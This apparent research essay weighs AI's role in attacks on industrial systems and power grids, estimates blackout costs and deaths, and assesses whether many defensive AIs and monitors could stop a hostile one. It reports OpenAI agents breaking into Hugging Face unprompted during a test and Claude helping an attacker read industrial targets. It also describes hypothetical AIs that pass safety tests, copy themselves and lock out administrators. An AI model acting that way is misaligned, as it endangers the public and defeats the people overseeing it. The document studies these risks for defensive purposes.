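If AI supplies knowledge of how to damage an industrial process, it could make destructive attacks much more common even without improving anyone's ability to break in. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of reaching a plant's controls, a 2% chance of knowing how to damage the process, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards. If these are independent, the attack has a 0.5% chance of success. Guaranteed access would only double that chance, while raising the chance of having the knowledge from 2% to 20% would multiply it by ten.

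Help Net Security thinks this began in Monterrey, because Claude explained the importance of an industrial server to an attacker who hadn't known it was there. That goes too far, because an attacker who recognises an industrial server knows where to go next, but not which pump to stop or what would happen if he did. Dragos, which examined the files, claims only that AI made industrial systems easier for intruders to notice and saved them time.

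Claroty, another industrial security company, has better evidence. Sean Tufts, its field technology chief, told Sabin that AI had recreated six months of manual research on a brand of refrigeration equipment in 28 minutes, for about $6. The hackers in France attacked the same brand. An Israeli incident responder said that AI appeared to be helping Iranian hackers understand such equipment quickly. If these accounts are accurate, AI is supplying real knowledge of how industrial machines work.

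But Claroty's researchers had already done the work once, so they knew what to ask and could tell whether the answer was right. A beginner might not notice when the AI confidently gave a wrong answer. And knowledge of one refrigerator model applies to thousands of shops, while each chemical plant or water works has its own pipes, limits and safeguards. Public documents may not describe these, in which case an attacker would have to get the information from inside the plant, for example by stealing diagrams, before AI could help him interpret it.

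The company trials leave this question mostly open. In Booz Allen's factory, the models worked out how to operate unfamiliar equipment but didn't have to work out how to wreck a process. Frenos supplied much of the information that a real attacker would struggle to find. In a better test, a model would get only the information an intruder could collect from a realistic plant, and engineers who know the plant would judge whether the resulting attack would cause lasting damage.

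The July attacks also suggest that some kinds of harm don't require process knowledge. Hackers interrupted water supplies and shut down a power plant with no known help from AI. Turning equipment off usually takes less understanding than making it destroy itself or poisoning people without setting off an alarm. So the process knowledge AI provides may matter most for severe attacks, for which there is the least evidence.

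Willingness to attack may also be scarce. Many states that could attack an enemy's water supply have presumably held back for fear of retaliation. Tufts told Sabin that geopolitics is driving the increase in industrial hacking more than AI is, because Iranian hackers have "taken the gloves off". The timing fits this, since the attacks on US water systems came during a war between the United States and Iran. But AI models were also improving quickly during those months, so the timing alone can't show which cause mattered more.

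Many security experts think AI is making industrial systems easier to attack. Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, interviewed several of them, who also expect AI to help defenders protect systems that used to be too specialised for them. The evidence supports a modest version of the claim. AI already saves attackers time, helps them recognise industrial targets and probably teaches them about common equipment, but nobody has shown that it can give a beginner enough knowledge to destroy a particular plant.

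### AI agents without a human attacker

There is no publicly known case of an AI agent reaching a plant's controls without a human attacker behind it. A person directed Claude in Monterrey, and the US agencies' August warning is about hackers who use AI as a tool. In Booz Allen's trials, its staff approved each dangerous step. Dragos reported in May 2026 that it had not seen autonomous AI compromise or disrupt infrastructure in any real attack it had investigated.

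Two months after that assessment, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test without anyone telling them to, which shows that an agent can break into a real organisation on its own initiative. But Hugging Face doesn't run industrial systems. To affect a physical process, an agent would have to recognise an industrial system and operate it. Models have now done these separately, in Monterrey and in Booz Allen's laboratory, both times under human direction.

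An agent might also have reached a controller without anyone noticing, because many industrial devices keep few logs. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that his company had seen more probing of internet-connected industrial equipment but found it difficult to tell how much was AI-driven. If investigators often can't tell whether AI was involved, they would find it even harder to tell whether a person had given the order.

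## How much harm an infrastructure failure can do

The harm from a blackout depends mainly on how many people lose power and for how long. Multiplying the two gives person-days, a rough unit for comparing outages. It usually understates the harm of long outages, because food spoils and batteries run down over time. But it is good enough to compare the 2015 attack that cut power to parts of Ukraine for a few hours with the disasters that people fear.

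### What a $100 billion blackout would take

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, estimates that an AI-enabled attack would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in economic damage. That is about $143 per person per day.

The 2015 attack in Ukraine was much smaller than GovAI's scenario. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* counts 225,000 affected customers, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* gives six hours as the longest outage. If every customer had lost power for six hours, the total would be about 56,000 customer-days. GovAI's scenario is about 12,000 times as large, which fits its statement that the scenario needs four orders of magnitude more disruption than any grid cyberattack on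 record. The comparison is rough, because one customer account can serve a whole family and many customers got their power back sooner. The US grid had avoided any large-scale breach as of March 2026, according to McDonnell (2026), in *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*.

GovAI examined two ways to cause such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could trigger a cascading failure and then keep the grid from recovering. GovAI found no single technical obstacle to either. The main constraint is organisational, since attackers would have to combine many skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

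Each extra target gives defenders another chance to notice the attack. If they have a 2% chance of spotting the intruders at any one site, they have an 87% chance of spotting them at least once across 100 sites (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The warning protects the other sites only if the company that notices passes it on. An attacker could also choose many small systems that each fall below the threshold for the full US grid security standards. In 2019, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the government had set that threshold without evaluating a coordinated attack on dispersed sites.

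AI might weaken this constraint faster than GovAI's conclusion suggests. A group that can't recruit a hundred skilled people might be able to run a hundred copies of an AI agent, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no trouble exchanging messages. But those agents attacked only one company, whereas utilities have different equipment and networks. Copies attacking many utilities would have to solve many different problems and then act at about the same time.

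The constraint also applies only to attackers who have to get into each site separately. If dozens of utilities ran the same AI model, a flaw in it could affect all of them without coordinated break-ins, though few utilities are known to give AI enough control for that.

### Why GovAI prefers a lower threshold

AI companies and governments use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. GovAI concludes that the ability to cause a grid attack that does $100 billion in damage is a poor threshold for triggering costly measures against such an attack. Its argument depends on who the attacker is.

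If AI let less skilled people carry out such an attack on the grid, it would probably also pose more serious risks in other domains. An AI that could replace a large, disciplined team of specialists would be useful for many other crimes. Some of these, such as releasing a pathogen that spreads by itself, would need far fewer things to succeed at the same time. Safeguards introduced only once AI could enable a grid attack might therefore come too late for the worse dangers.

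The most capable states may already be able to do this much damage without AI. Outside a war, the prospect of retaliation or escalation holds them back, so GovAI thinks the effect of making the attack easier for them is unclear. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a scenario with this kind of restraint, in which the attacker wants the option to inflict billions of dollars in losses during a crisis without doing enough damage to guarantee retaliation. In its example of an attack on a large utility, about a million customers lose power.

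GovAI thinks $10 billion attacks are qualitatively easier and may make a better threshold. At $143 per person per day, an outage would reach $10 billion if ten million people lost power for a week, or if a million customers, at 2.5 people per account, lost it for four weeks. The NotPetya cyberattack caused more than $10 billion in damage and halted the shipping company Maersk for a week, according to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, but it did so mostly through companies' computers and not by blacking out a region.

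### Why Lloyd's estimated up to $1 trillion

A much higher estimate comes from a report that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, produced with the University of Cambridge. *Business Blackout* (2015) describes a hypothetical attack that blacks out 93 million people in 15 US states and Washington, DC, by damaging 50 of the region's 676 large generators, or 100 in the most extreme variant. Several companies notice odd network traffic beforehand, but they take it for a fault and don't tell one another.

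Because power returns gradually, Lloyd's measured the size of each variant as the number of days the whole region would have to be without power to produce the same total outage. The person-days below are that number multiplied by 93 million people.

| Variant | Equivalent days without power | Person-days | Direct loss | Lost GDP over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 3.78 | 352 million | $61 billion | $243 billion |
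| Middle | 8.08 | 751 million | $130 billion | $544 billion |
| Extreme | 13.83 | 1,286 million | $223 billion | $1,024 billion |

The direct loss, mostly the sales and output that businesses lose while the power is off, is about $173 per person-day in every variant, which is close to GovAI's $143. The middle variant is nearly the same size as GovAI's blackout, and its direct loss is $130 billion. So the two estimates roughly agree if GovAI's $100 billion is a figure for direct losses.

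The rest of the gap is economic damage that continues after power is restored. Lloyd's used a model of the whole economy to estimate the blackout's losses over five years, which came to four to five times the direct losses. These losses grow faster than the length of the outage, because in a long blackout businesses move away and investors take their money elsewhere. The estimate also depends on an assumed drop in market confidence, 5% in the mildest variant and 20% in the extreme one, and no US blackout has lasted long enough to check either figure.

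Kelly, Leverett and colleagues (2016), in *Integrated Infrastructure*, applied a similar method to Britain. In its scenarios, rolling blackouts affect 9 to 13 million customers over three to twelve weeks, and the economy loses £49 billion to £442 billion over five years. This total loss is again four to five times the losses to individual sectors. The same Cambridge centre produced both studies, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

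According to *Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructures* (2022), the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada left 50 million people without power for two days and cost the US economy about $6 billion. That is only about $60 per person per day, though the true figure is higher if many people got their power back sooner, and it would also be higher in today's dollars.

Researchers also disagree about how easily an attack could cause a large blackout. Carnegie Mellon University researchers point out that many studies use artificial or outdated grid models that lack the reserves and backup capacity of a real grid, which can exaggerate the danger. But most studies assume that the grid is operating normally, which can understate the danger because weaknesses often appear when the grid is already under stress.

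Lloyd's judged its scenario improbable, but likely enough to fall within the one-in-200-year risks that insurers must be able to survive. If the risk were exactly one in 200 each year, the chance of such an attack in the eleven years since 2015 would be only about 5%, so the fact that none has happened is weak evidence against the estimate.

A loss of $100 billion is also close to what ordinary power interruptions are estimated to cost the US economy each year. Lloyd's cites an estimate of about $96 billion, two thirds of it from interruptions of five minutes or less, though the true figure could be anywhere from $36 billion to $156 billion. One expert surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought that cyberattacks involving AI already exceed that study's economic threshold for a catastrophe.

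### How many people blackouts kill

The blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 is the best-studied recent case. Officials reported eight deaths, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, looked for deaths that the official count had missed. They trained statistical models on daily deaths from 2010 to 2024, adjusting for temperature, holidays and the COVID-19 pandemic, to predict how many people would have died without the blackout.

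In Spain, 167 more people died than expected on the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. Many were women aged 85 or over. Portugal had no clear increase. Over the whole week, the increase in Spain was no longer clear either, perhaps because some very frail people died only a few days earlier than they would have anyway.

García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, had earlier estimated 147 excess deaths in Spain over the same three days. Their estimate ranged from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more, so their study alone couldn't rule out that the outage had no effect on deaths. Because both studies counted deaths in Spain over the same days, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

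The official figure is 8 rather than 167 because officials mainly count deaths with an obvious link to the blackout. Half of the eight resulted from improvised heat, light or power, such as generator fumes and fires. Officials are less likely to count a woman whose heart failed because a nurse couldn't reach her. Similarly, the usual figure for the 2003 North American blackout is 11 deaths, but Konstantinoudis and Riou cite research that linked the blackout to a 25% rise in deaths from causes other than accidents.

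The harm a blackout does depends heavily on the weather. Spain and Portugal lost power on a mild spring day, but Texas lost it during a severe freeze in February 2021. The state health department attributed 246 deaths to the storm, many of them from cold. That total doesn't isolate the effect of the blackout, since a storm like this kills some people even when the heating works.

*Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* comes closer to isolating the effect of losing power or water by comparing homes that went through the same storm. Of 1,174 Texas nursing homes, 231 reported losing one or the other. The mortality rate in those homes was 0.13 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, or about 13 extra deaths per 10,000 residents. The homes that lost service may have differed from the rest in other ways, but the study compares how each group's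 death rate changed.

These cases allow a rough estimate of how many people GovAI's blackout might kill. About 55 million people live in the affected regions of Spain and Portugal, so ten hours without power comes to about 23 million person-days. At a rate of 167 deaths per 23 million person-days, 700 million person-days would mean about 5,000 deaths, with a range of roughly 900 to 9,000.

Another method gives a similar answer. About 17,000 of every 100 million Americans die in an ordinary week. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite an 11% rise in deaths during a 2019 blackout in Tokyo and the 25% rise in 2003. If deaths rose by 11% to 25% for a week, about 1,900 to 4,300 more people would die.

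Both methods suggest that a $100 billion blackout would kill thousands of people, though they could greatly underestimate the deaths if it happened in extreme heat or cold, or lasted long enough for hospitals to run out of fuel. Saeri and colleagues treat $100 billion in losses and a million deaths as the same level of catastrophe, but by these estimates a blackout that costly would kill at most a hundredth as many people.

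### What limits the damage

Operators can often restore power by working around the failed systems, as they did by hand in Ukraine. According to Hunton, a law firm that summarised NERC's report on the attack, the attackers had spent about six months studying the utility's systems, and the utility had to work under constraints for a long time after power returned. An attack can therefore leave a control system damaged for months even if customers lose power for only one evening.

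After a total grid collapse, operators need a procedure called a black start, because most power stations need electricity to start up. A few stations can start by themselves, and each supplies a small area around it, called an island. Engineers add customers and other power stations to each island a little at a time, so that supply keeps matching demand, and then join the islands together.

Portugal used such islands to restore power after the 2025 blackout. According to Power Peak Digest, some of the first attempts failed and certain lines kept disconnecting. But Portugal's transmission system was fully working again at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00, less than 16 hours after the collapse. Parts of northern Spain and Andalusia, which are nearest the links to France and Morocco, had power by about 17:00 on the first day. *Blackout in Spain* reports that 55% of the national supply was back by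 22:55.

The operators restored power without a full explanation of what had happened. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the collapse as the first of its kind in continental Europe, and the investigation took almost a year. In the Lloyd's scenario, by contrast, some areas have no power for up to two weeks because companies won't reconnect their generators until they know what damaged them. The difference may be reasonable, since Spanish operators had little reason to think that restarting would destroy their equipment, while a utility that had just seen a generator explode would be more cautious.

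Separating regional grids also limits the damage. When the power links between Spain and France disconnected during the blackout of 28 April 2025, Spain lost a source of help, but the collapse didn't spread across Europe. Outside Spain and Portugal, there were only brief disturbances in a small area of south-west France, according to TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout*.

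If installed AI failed in a way that cut off customers' power without damaging equipment, the result would probably be more like the Iberian blackout than the Lloyd's scenario. Operators could disconnect the AI, restart the grid and investigate later. The failure would be much worse if the AI damaged equipment or if operators no longer knew how to restart the grid without it.

### What prolongs a blackout

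Replacing broken equipment takes far longer than reconnecting a disconnected line. In the Lloyd's scenario, the damaged generators are out of service for three and a half to five and a half months on average. Customers get their power back much sooner because more than 85% of the region's large generators are undamaged. To cause a blackout of several months, an attacker would have to destroy a larger share of the generators, or equipment that is harder to replace.

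The largest transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so it can travel long distances, may be the best example. Manufacturers build them to order, and a replacement can take more than a year. The United States lacks the capacity to manufacture the extra-high-voltage ones, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid Federal Investments Digitization and Supply Chain Strategy* (2026). A country that loses a few transformers can wait for imports, but if many countries lost them at once, they would compete for the output of the same factories.

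A long blackout also disables the services that people need to repair it. The Lloyd's scenario shows how the problems build up:

- Mobile networks keep working for several hours, until their batteries run down and their generators run out of fuel. Emergency services then have trouble finding out which areas need help.
- Petrol stations can't pump fuel, so repair crews and backup generators run short.
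- Water pumps stop, and sewage works without power contaminate a supply that serves two million people.
- A chemical plant with a broken backup generator lets a dangerous compound into the water, and 10,000 people need treatment.

The dependencies in these fictional events are real. *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm* found that people around Houston had power cuts, burst pipes and a loss of access to food in the same few days. The Iberian blackout ended before many backup supplies had run out, which is one reason to be careful about using its death rate to predict the toll of a week-long blackout.

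Repeated attacks could prolong a blackout even if no equipment is damaged. In the British scenario, engineers restore each substation within a few hours, but the attackers disable it again. The crisis ends only when investigators find the cause and remove it everywhere. Poor coordination could delay this work. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* argues that the US government's handling of smaller cyberattacks shows weaknesses in central leadership and in cooperation between agencies.

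Even so, most analysts expect a blackout to last only a limited time. In 2017, the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that a cyberattack could cut power to large parts of the United States, for days in most places and several weeks in others, which is close to what Lloyd's described.

### From a national disaster to a threat to survival

Some writers expect far worse. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2023 that AI-enhanced attacks could be deadly for the billions of people who rely on critical infrastructure. The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, has since argued that an AI able to carry out an entire attack on infrastructure by itself could do harm "comparable with nuclear weapons". The Secure the Grid Coalition, which campaigns for better protection of the grid, claims in its *Grid Vulnerability Assessment* (2024) that a 30-day national blackout would destroy US infrastructure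 and kill "vast swaths of the population".

The table shows how far these fears are from anything that has happened.

| Outage | Size | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 (cyberattack) | 225,000 customers for up to 6 hours | about 56,000 (customer-days) |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 55 million people for about 10 hours | 23 million |
| North America, 2003 | 50 million people for two days | 100 million |
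| GovAI's scenario | 100 million people for a week | 700 million |
| Lloyd's extreme variant | 93 million people for the equivalent of 13.8 days | 1.3 billion |
| Secure the Grid Coalition's scenario | 340 million people for 30 days | 10 billion |
| The whole world for a year | 8 billion people | 3 trillion |

The closest real case to the Coalition's scenario is Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017, when some people had no electricity for months. The island's government adopted an estimate of 2,975 excess deaths, or about one in every 1,100 people. At that rate, a similar disaster across the whole United States would kill about 300,000 people, which is comparable to the toll of a nuclear attack on a large city but less than 0.1% of the population. The toll of a national blackout could be much higher, because Puerto Rico received help from a mainland that still had power. It could also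 be lower, because some of the deaths came from storm damage that a blackout wouldn't cause.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) also uses Hurricane Maria, to estimate the economic harm from a fictional AI system. The system pursues "perfect security", locks administrators out and is hard to remove because it has embedded itself in firmware and backups. The estimate scales Maria's damage up to the entire United States. Maria caused about $90 billion in damage, or 87% of Puerto Rico's yearly GDP, and the same share of US GDP would be about $26 trillion. This probably overstates the damage, because much of Maria's cost came from wrecked buildings, and a software failure would leave buildings standing.

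To threaten humanity's survival, an infrastructure failure would have to affect nearly every country. Cascading failures can't spread between unconnected power grids, so failures on that scale would need a shared cause, such as an AI model used in all of them or an attacker targeting them all at once.

The failure would then have to last for months or years, despite the efforts of everyone who knew how to run a power station. An accidental failure is unlikely to last that long, because a faulty model doesn't interfere with repairs. Something would have to keep destroying equipment or attacking the people fixing it.

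Even a permanent global blackout probably wouldn't kill everyone. It could cause a famine that killed billions, since today's population depends on powered water pumps, fuel, factory-made fertiliser and refrigerated food. But about a billion people lived without an electric grid in 1800, and hundreds of millions still have no electricity at home. Some of them grow their own food and would be much less affected than people in cities. Civilisation could collapse for a long time without humanity dying out. It is much harder to estimate whether the survivors could rebuild than how many there would be.

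Extinction would therefore need a further cause. A country that lost its power and water might start a nuclear war, or a pandemic might spread while hospitals had no electricity. A hostile AI that no longer needed people could keep attacking the survivors, but it would have other weapons, so protecting the grid wouldn't be enough to stop it.

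## The argument that many benign AI systems would stop a hostile one

Banks, laboratories, utilities and millions of individuals already use AI systems, and some people expect those systems to stop a hostile one before it does much harm.

The argument has two versions that are easy to confuse. The first relies on general-purpose AI, such as chatbots used by every household in a town. If capable assistants and agents are everywhere, a hostile system will keep running into others that report it, fight back or refuse to help it, even though nobody installed them as guards. The second relies on AI that people build for defence and place where they expect an attack, such as an intrusion detector connected to a town's water works.

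### General-purpose AI everywhere

Sam Altman and Elon Musk made the general version of this argument when they helped to found OpenAI in December 2015. Steven Levy asked them whether giving away powerful AI would also empower a "Dr. Evil". According to the interview extracts in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Altman replied that humanity restrains its villains because most people are good and can act together. He expected "many, many AIs" to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He worried more about a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong. Musk also thought many AI systems were probably better than a few. OpenAI's founding statement, which MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes, called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely".

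Altman's comparison with people leaves out much of what stops criminals. Good people outnumber criminals, but they also rely on locks, police and courts, and most criminals are no more capable than their neighbours. So the comparison supports having many AI systems of similar strength, plus institutions that let them act against a bad one.

David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, has tried to design such institutions. He argues in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* that soon only AI systems will be quick enough to catch other AI systems that cheat, so people should make them compete and inform on one another, much as opposing lawyers do. Foresight Institute's *Mind Children* traces this hope to an earlier book of the same name by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

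Brin's plan works roughly like this:

- Every AI above a certain level of ability has a registered identity, anchored in a particular piece of computer hardware because a purely digital identity is easier to fake. Most of its work can still run elsewhere.
- People and other AI systems check this identity and refuse to do business with an AI that has none.
- A registered AI has to vouch for any system below the threshold.
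- An AI that helps stop another's bad behaviour earns a reward, such as more memory or processing power.

The identities matter because people can't hold an AI accountable if they can't tell it apart from a thousand copies of itself. Brin's evidence is that competition in markets, science, courts and democracies has restrained powerful people better than anything else. He admits that it has never worked perfectly and he doesn't know whether it will work for AI.

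Brin's plan to register AI identities suits commerce better than infrastructure. A bank can refuse to deal with an unregistered AI, but an AI that breaks into a waterworks doesn't need anyone's agreement. Many industrial controllers carry out commands without checking who sent them, so a register wouldn't protect them until operators replaced the equipment.

### AI built to defend

The neural network pioneer Yann LeCun suggested building a narrow AI whose only purpose would be to destroy a hostile general one, in a Facebook post reproduced in Muehlhauser's *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (2016). He reasoned that the narrow AI could devote all its resources to the fight, while the hostile AI would have to spend some of its own on taking over the world. Muehlhauser didn't respond to this suggestion because LeCun had labelled the post "not being really serious".

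LeCun made the same argument, without using the label, in a 2019 Facebook debate with Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He claimed that a specialised defender with similar computing resources would win every time, because specialised machines always beat general ones. He also compared defensive AI to a police force with authority over AI systems but not over people.

In 2016, LeCun gave the example of a $30 toy that beats people at chess to show that a specialist can be superior. But the toy wins because its opponent has to play chess. A hostile AI could choose a different kind of attack, and a defender that specialises in network intrusions wouldn't notice a bribed employee. Specialisation is therefore an advantage only if people know in advance what they need to defend.

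*To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) proposes a "digital immune system" made up of many such specialists. Each would learn known attack patterns and what normal activity looks like in one setting, then flag or contain anything unusual. At a substation, for example, one might detect unfamiliar code or an odd voltage before the equipment was damaged. At a company that makes DNA to order, another would compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens. Banks already use similar models to flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds.

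Nouri's comparison with banks is encouraging but imperfect, because banks see fraud every day and can learn from it, while destructive attacks on power grids are rare. A grid detector therefore has to rely mostly on a model of normal operation. An unprecedented heat wave would also look abnormal, and a detector that disconnected equipment in response could cause a blackout.

Nouri writes that "off‑the‑shelf chatbots won't defend the grid". He wants the US government to pay for specialised models, test them and help small utilities install them. If he is right, the spread of general-purpose AI does little for a water utility that can't afford a defensive system.

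Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argues more broadly in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* for speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, whether or not they involve AI. In a comment on an article that cites the essay, Seth Herd wrote that such defences could help against AI of roughly human ability but not against AI that can plan and invent at a truly superhuman level. He thought they might add months or years of safety.

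### What the argument requires

In both versions, the benign systems have to meet six conditions:

1. There are enough of them, and the hostile system isn't far stronger.
2. They are independent, so that whatever fools or corrupts one doesn't affect them all.
3. They can detect the hostile system wherever it attacks.
4. They have the authority to act against it.
5. They are willing to act against it.
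6. They act early enough.

The argument also depends on the defending systems being benign. Bengio agrees in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that AI could help defend against hostile AI, but points out that people would probably need to know how to build safe AI first. If most AI systems had the same hidden flaw as the hostile one, adding more of them would make the problem worse.

### Numbers don't help if one system is far ahead

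Many AI systems together might still fail to stop one that is much more capable. Bengio accepts that a large and diverse set of safe AI systems "of comparable intelligence" should help to counter a hostile one. His main worry is that someone will discover a better algorithm, run it on the huge computers that already exist, and suddenly have a system far more capable than the rest.

A 2015 Slate Star Codex post made a similar objection to OpenAI's plan. If a careful team publishes the design for a very powerful AI but plans to test it for years before switching it on, a careless team can download the design and run it immediately. Giving everyone the technology therefore lets the most careless person decide when it is first switched on. If that person's AI improves from far below human ability to far above it within a month, nobody else has time to build a rival.

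The blog conceded that the outcome could be very different if AI improved slowly. Then there would probably be many systems of similar strength, and people could adjust them until they cooperated well. Progress since 2015 has looked more like this slower path, because capabilities have grown over years and several companies have had comparable models. That is some evidence for Altman's side, though it doesn't rule out a sudden jump later.

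Defenders also don't always have to be as clever as the attacker. A mechanical relief valve opens at a set pressure no matter who caused the rise, and a simple monitor can report that a pump is running too fast. Weak systems are more useful for tasks like these, where an attack has detectable physical effects, than for outwitting a hostile AI in an open-ended contest.

### Fifty systems that might behave as one

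If any one of many systems can raise the alarm, even poor detectors work well together. Suppose 50 systems each have a 10% chance of detecting a hostile AI. If they do so independently, the chance that at least one detects it is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99%.

But AI systems are prone to common-cause failure, since many companies use copies of the same few models, and different models are trained on much of the same text. To account for this, let *c* be the probability that all 50 systems behave identically. When they do, the chance of an alarm is only 10%, the same as for a single system. The overall chance of an alarm is 0.1*c* + 0.995(1 − *c*).

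| Chance that all 50 behave as one (*c*) | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 55% |
| 0.9 | 19% |
| 1 | 10% |

Adding more systems of the same kind hardly helps. At *c* = 0.9, even a million of them would have a 19% chance of raising the alarm. Five independent systems would have a 41% chance, so a water company would do better with five unrelated detectors than with a million closely related ones. Better detectors help in either case. If each of the 50 related systems had a 50% chance of noticing the hostile AI, the chance of an alarm at *c* = 0.9 would rise from 19% to 55%.

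Nobody knows the real value of *c*, and it probably depends on why the AI is hostile. If a flaw in training turned one copy of a model against people, other copies could have the same flaw. But if a criminal gave one copy a harmful order, copies that never received it might still recognise the attack. Brin thinks AI systems are suited to watching other AI systems because they are "made of the same stuff as the watched".

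The obvious remedy is to use defenders from different developers, with different training and data sources, but keeping them separate takes continuing effort. Brin (2026), in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI systems to split easily into separate units but thinks they may struggle to stay separate enough to compete sincerely. Market pressure also works against separation, because a company that sells the best detector will tend to win most of the customers.

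The model also leaves out false alarms. If each of the 50 independent systems raises a false alarm on 1% of days, there will be at least one false alarm on about 39% of days, and operators will soon start to ignore them. If operators respond only when at least two systems agree, false alarms fall to about 9% of days, and the chance of catching the hostile AI is still about 97%. But agreement is good evidence only if the systems are independent, because 50 copies of one system could all mistake the same heat wave for an attack.

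### A hundred sites that must all hold

For other tasks, a single failure is enough for the attacker to succeed. Suppose that 100 sites each have an independent 99% chance of withstanding an attack, and the defence works only if they all do. The chance that they all hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise this to 90%, each site would have to fail only about once in a thousand attacks.

Whether a task resembles the 50 alarms or the 100 sites depends largely on what the attacker needs.

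| Task | What the defence needs | Which model it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering that an AI is secretly copying itself | One system to notice and someone to believe it | 50 alarms |
| Finding a flaw in widely used software | One system to find it | 50 alarms |
| Fixing that flaw everywhere | Every operator to install the fix in time | 100 sites |
| Stopping anyone from ordering the DNA of a dangerous pathogen | Every supplier to refuse | 100 sites |
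| Preventing harm at any water works in a country | Every water works to hold | 100 sites |
| Preventing a blackout that requires attacks on dozens of sites | One site to notice early and warn the others | 50 alarms |

Many defences have one step where a single success is enough and another where everyone must succeed. If 50 independent systems look for a software flaw, one of them will almost certainly find it. But if 100 utilities then have to install the fix, and each has an independent 99% chance of doing so in time, the chance that all of them are safe is only about 37%. More AI would help find flaws faster, but a utility that can't stop its pumps for maintenance until next month would remain vulnerable until then.

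The best design also differs between the two models. Independence makes an alarm more likely but makes it less likely that all 100 sites hold. If every site used the same defence, as when many plants run copies of one AI model, all of them would hold 99% of the time and all would fail together the other 1%. A country might reasonably accept a higher chance that one water works fails in return for a much lower chance that they all do.

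In a note on the forum LessWrong, Michael Thiessen argues that defenders face an even harder problem. An AI protecting a house can't just guard the door, because an attacker could cut off the electricity or destroy its processor with a laser. To be safe, the AI would have to monitor and control a huge part of the world outside the house, possibly all of it.

Thiessen's argument is right about perfect security, but backups reduce how much of the world a defender has to watch. A house with a battery can function without outside power, and a spare computer can replace a damaged one. It also follows from his argument that aiming for perfect security would be risky, since an AI that controlled everything to protect people could do enormous damage if it went wrong.

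Otto Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, consider defenders who must protect several domains at once, such as computers, biology and public information. They recommend overlapping defences, so that one catches what another misses. They also propose a "single domain theorem", which states that the whole defence fails if an attacker can win in any one domain where winning is enough to take over the world. This is true by definition and doesn't show that such a domain exists. The most worrying candidate they discuss is biology. In estimates they describe as speculative, they judge that attackers currently have a strong advantage there and a moderate one in computer security.

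Barten and Martin describe a hypothetical attack in which a logistics AI passes its safety tests, hides copies of itself in other computers and breaks into warehouse control systems. Security software detects the unusual network traffic, a separate monitor detects that the AI is using too much computing power, and people then isolate the AI. Each detector needs only a small part of the evidence and no knowledge of the AI's plan. The example shows how overlapping defences could work, but Barten and Martin assumed that the alarms would sound and that people would respond in time.

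Bengio doubts that current computer defences are ready for such an attack. He writes that people designed them to stop individual programs carefully written by a human attacker, while an AI might launch many different programs at once. Evidence is needed to establish how quickly defenders are improving.

### What the law lets a defender do

A benign AI may detect an attack but have no right to stop it. Barten and Martin argue that a defensive AI has to obey the law because its owners would be liable if it didn't, while a hostile AI can break into computers, steal money and bribe people. They compare five forms a defensive AI could take.

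| Form of defensive AI | What it could do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Private security company | Protect its clients' own systems | It has few powers outside those systems |
| Police | Act against an AI that breaks the law | It has to wait for a crime and stay within its own country |
| Army | Act against targets abroad | It usually can't act against its own citizens, and could start a war |
| Security service | Act secretly at home or abroad | Other countries may retaliate if they discover it |
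| Sovereign (an AI that runs a government or closely advises its leader) | Do anything the constitution allows | People would have to trust it with the powers of a state |

The owner's attitude matters too. If an AI has escaped its owner's control, the owner can give others permission to stop it. But an owner may not believe that the AI is dangerous, or may want it to take over. A defender would then need police powers, and might have to wait until the AI broke the law, which would never happen if the AI gained power entirely by legal persuasion.

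Barten and Martin wrote their article partly with AI and don't cite particular laws, so their table of powers is a rough guide. They also acknowledge that obeying the law has advantages, because a defender can openly hire people, raise money, ask the authorities for help and tell the public what it has found. Governments could also give defensive AI more powers, although citizens might resent how it used them.

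These limits matter less at a waterworks than in a contest for control of the world. A water company can disconnect an intruder from its own network without anyone's permission. It needs the police only for pursuing the intruder onto other people's computers. The legal objection is therefore stronger against LeCun's idea of a defender that hunts down a hostile AI than against Nouri's idea of a detector that protects one plant.

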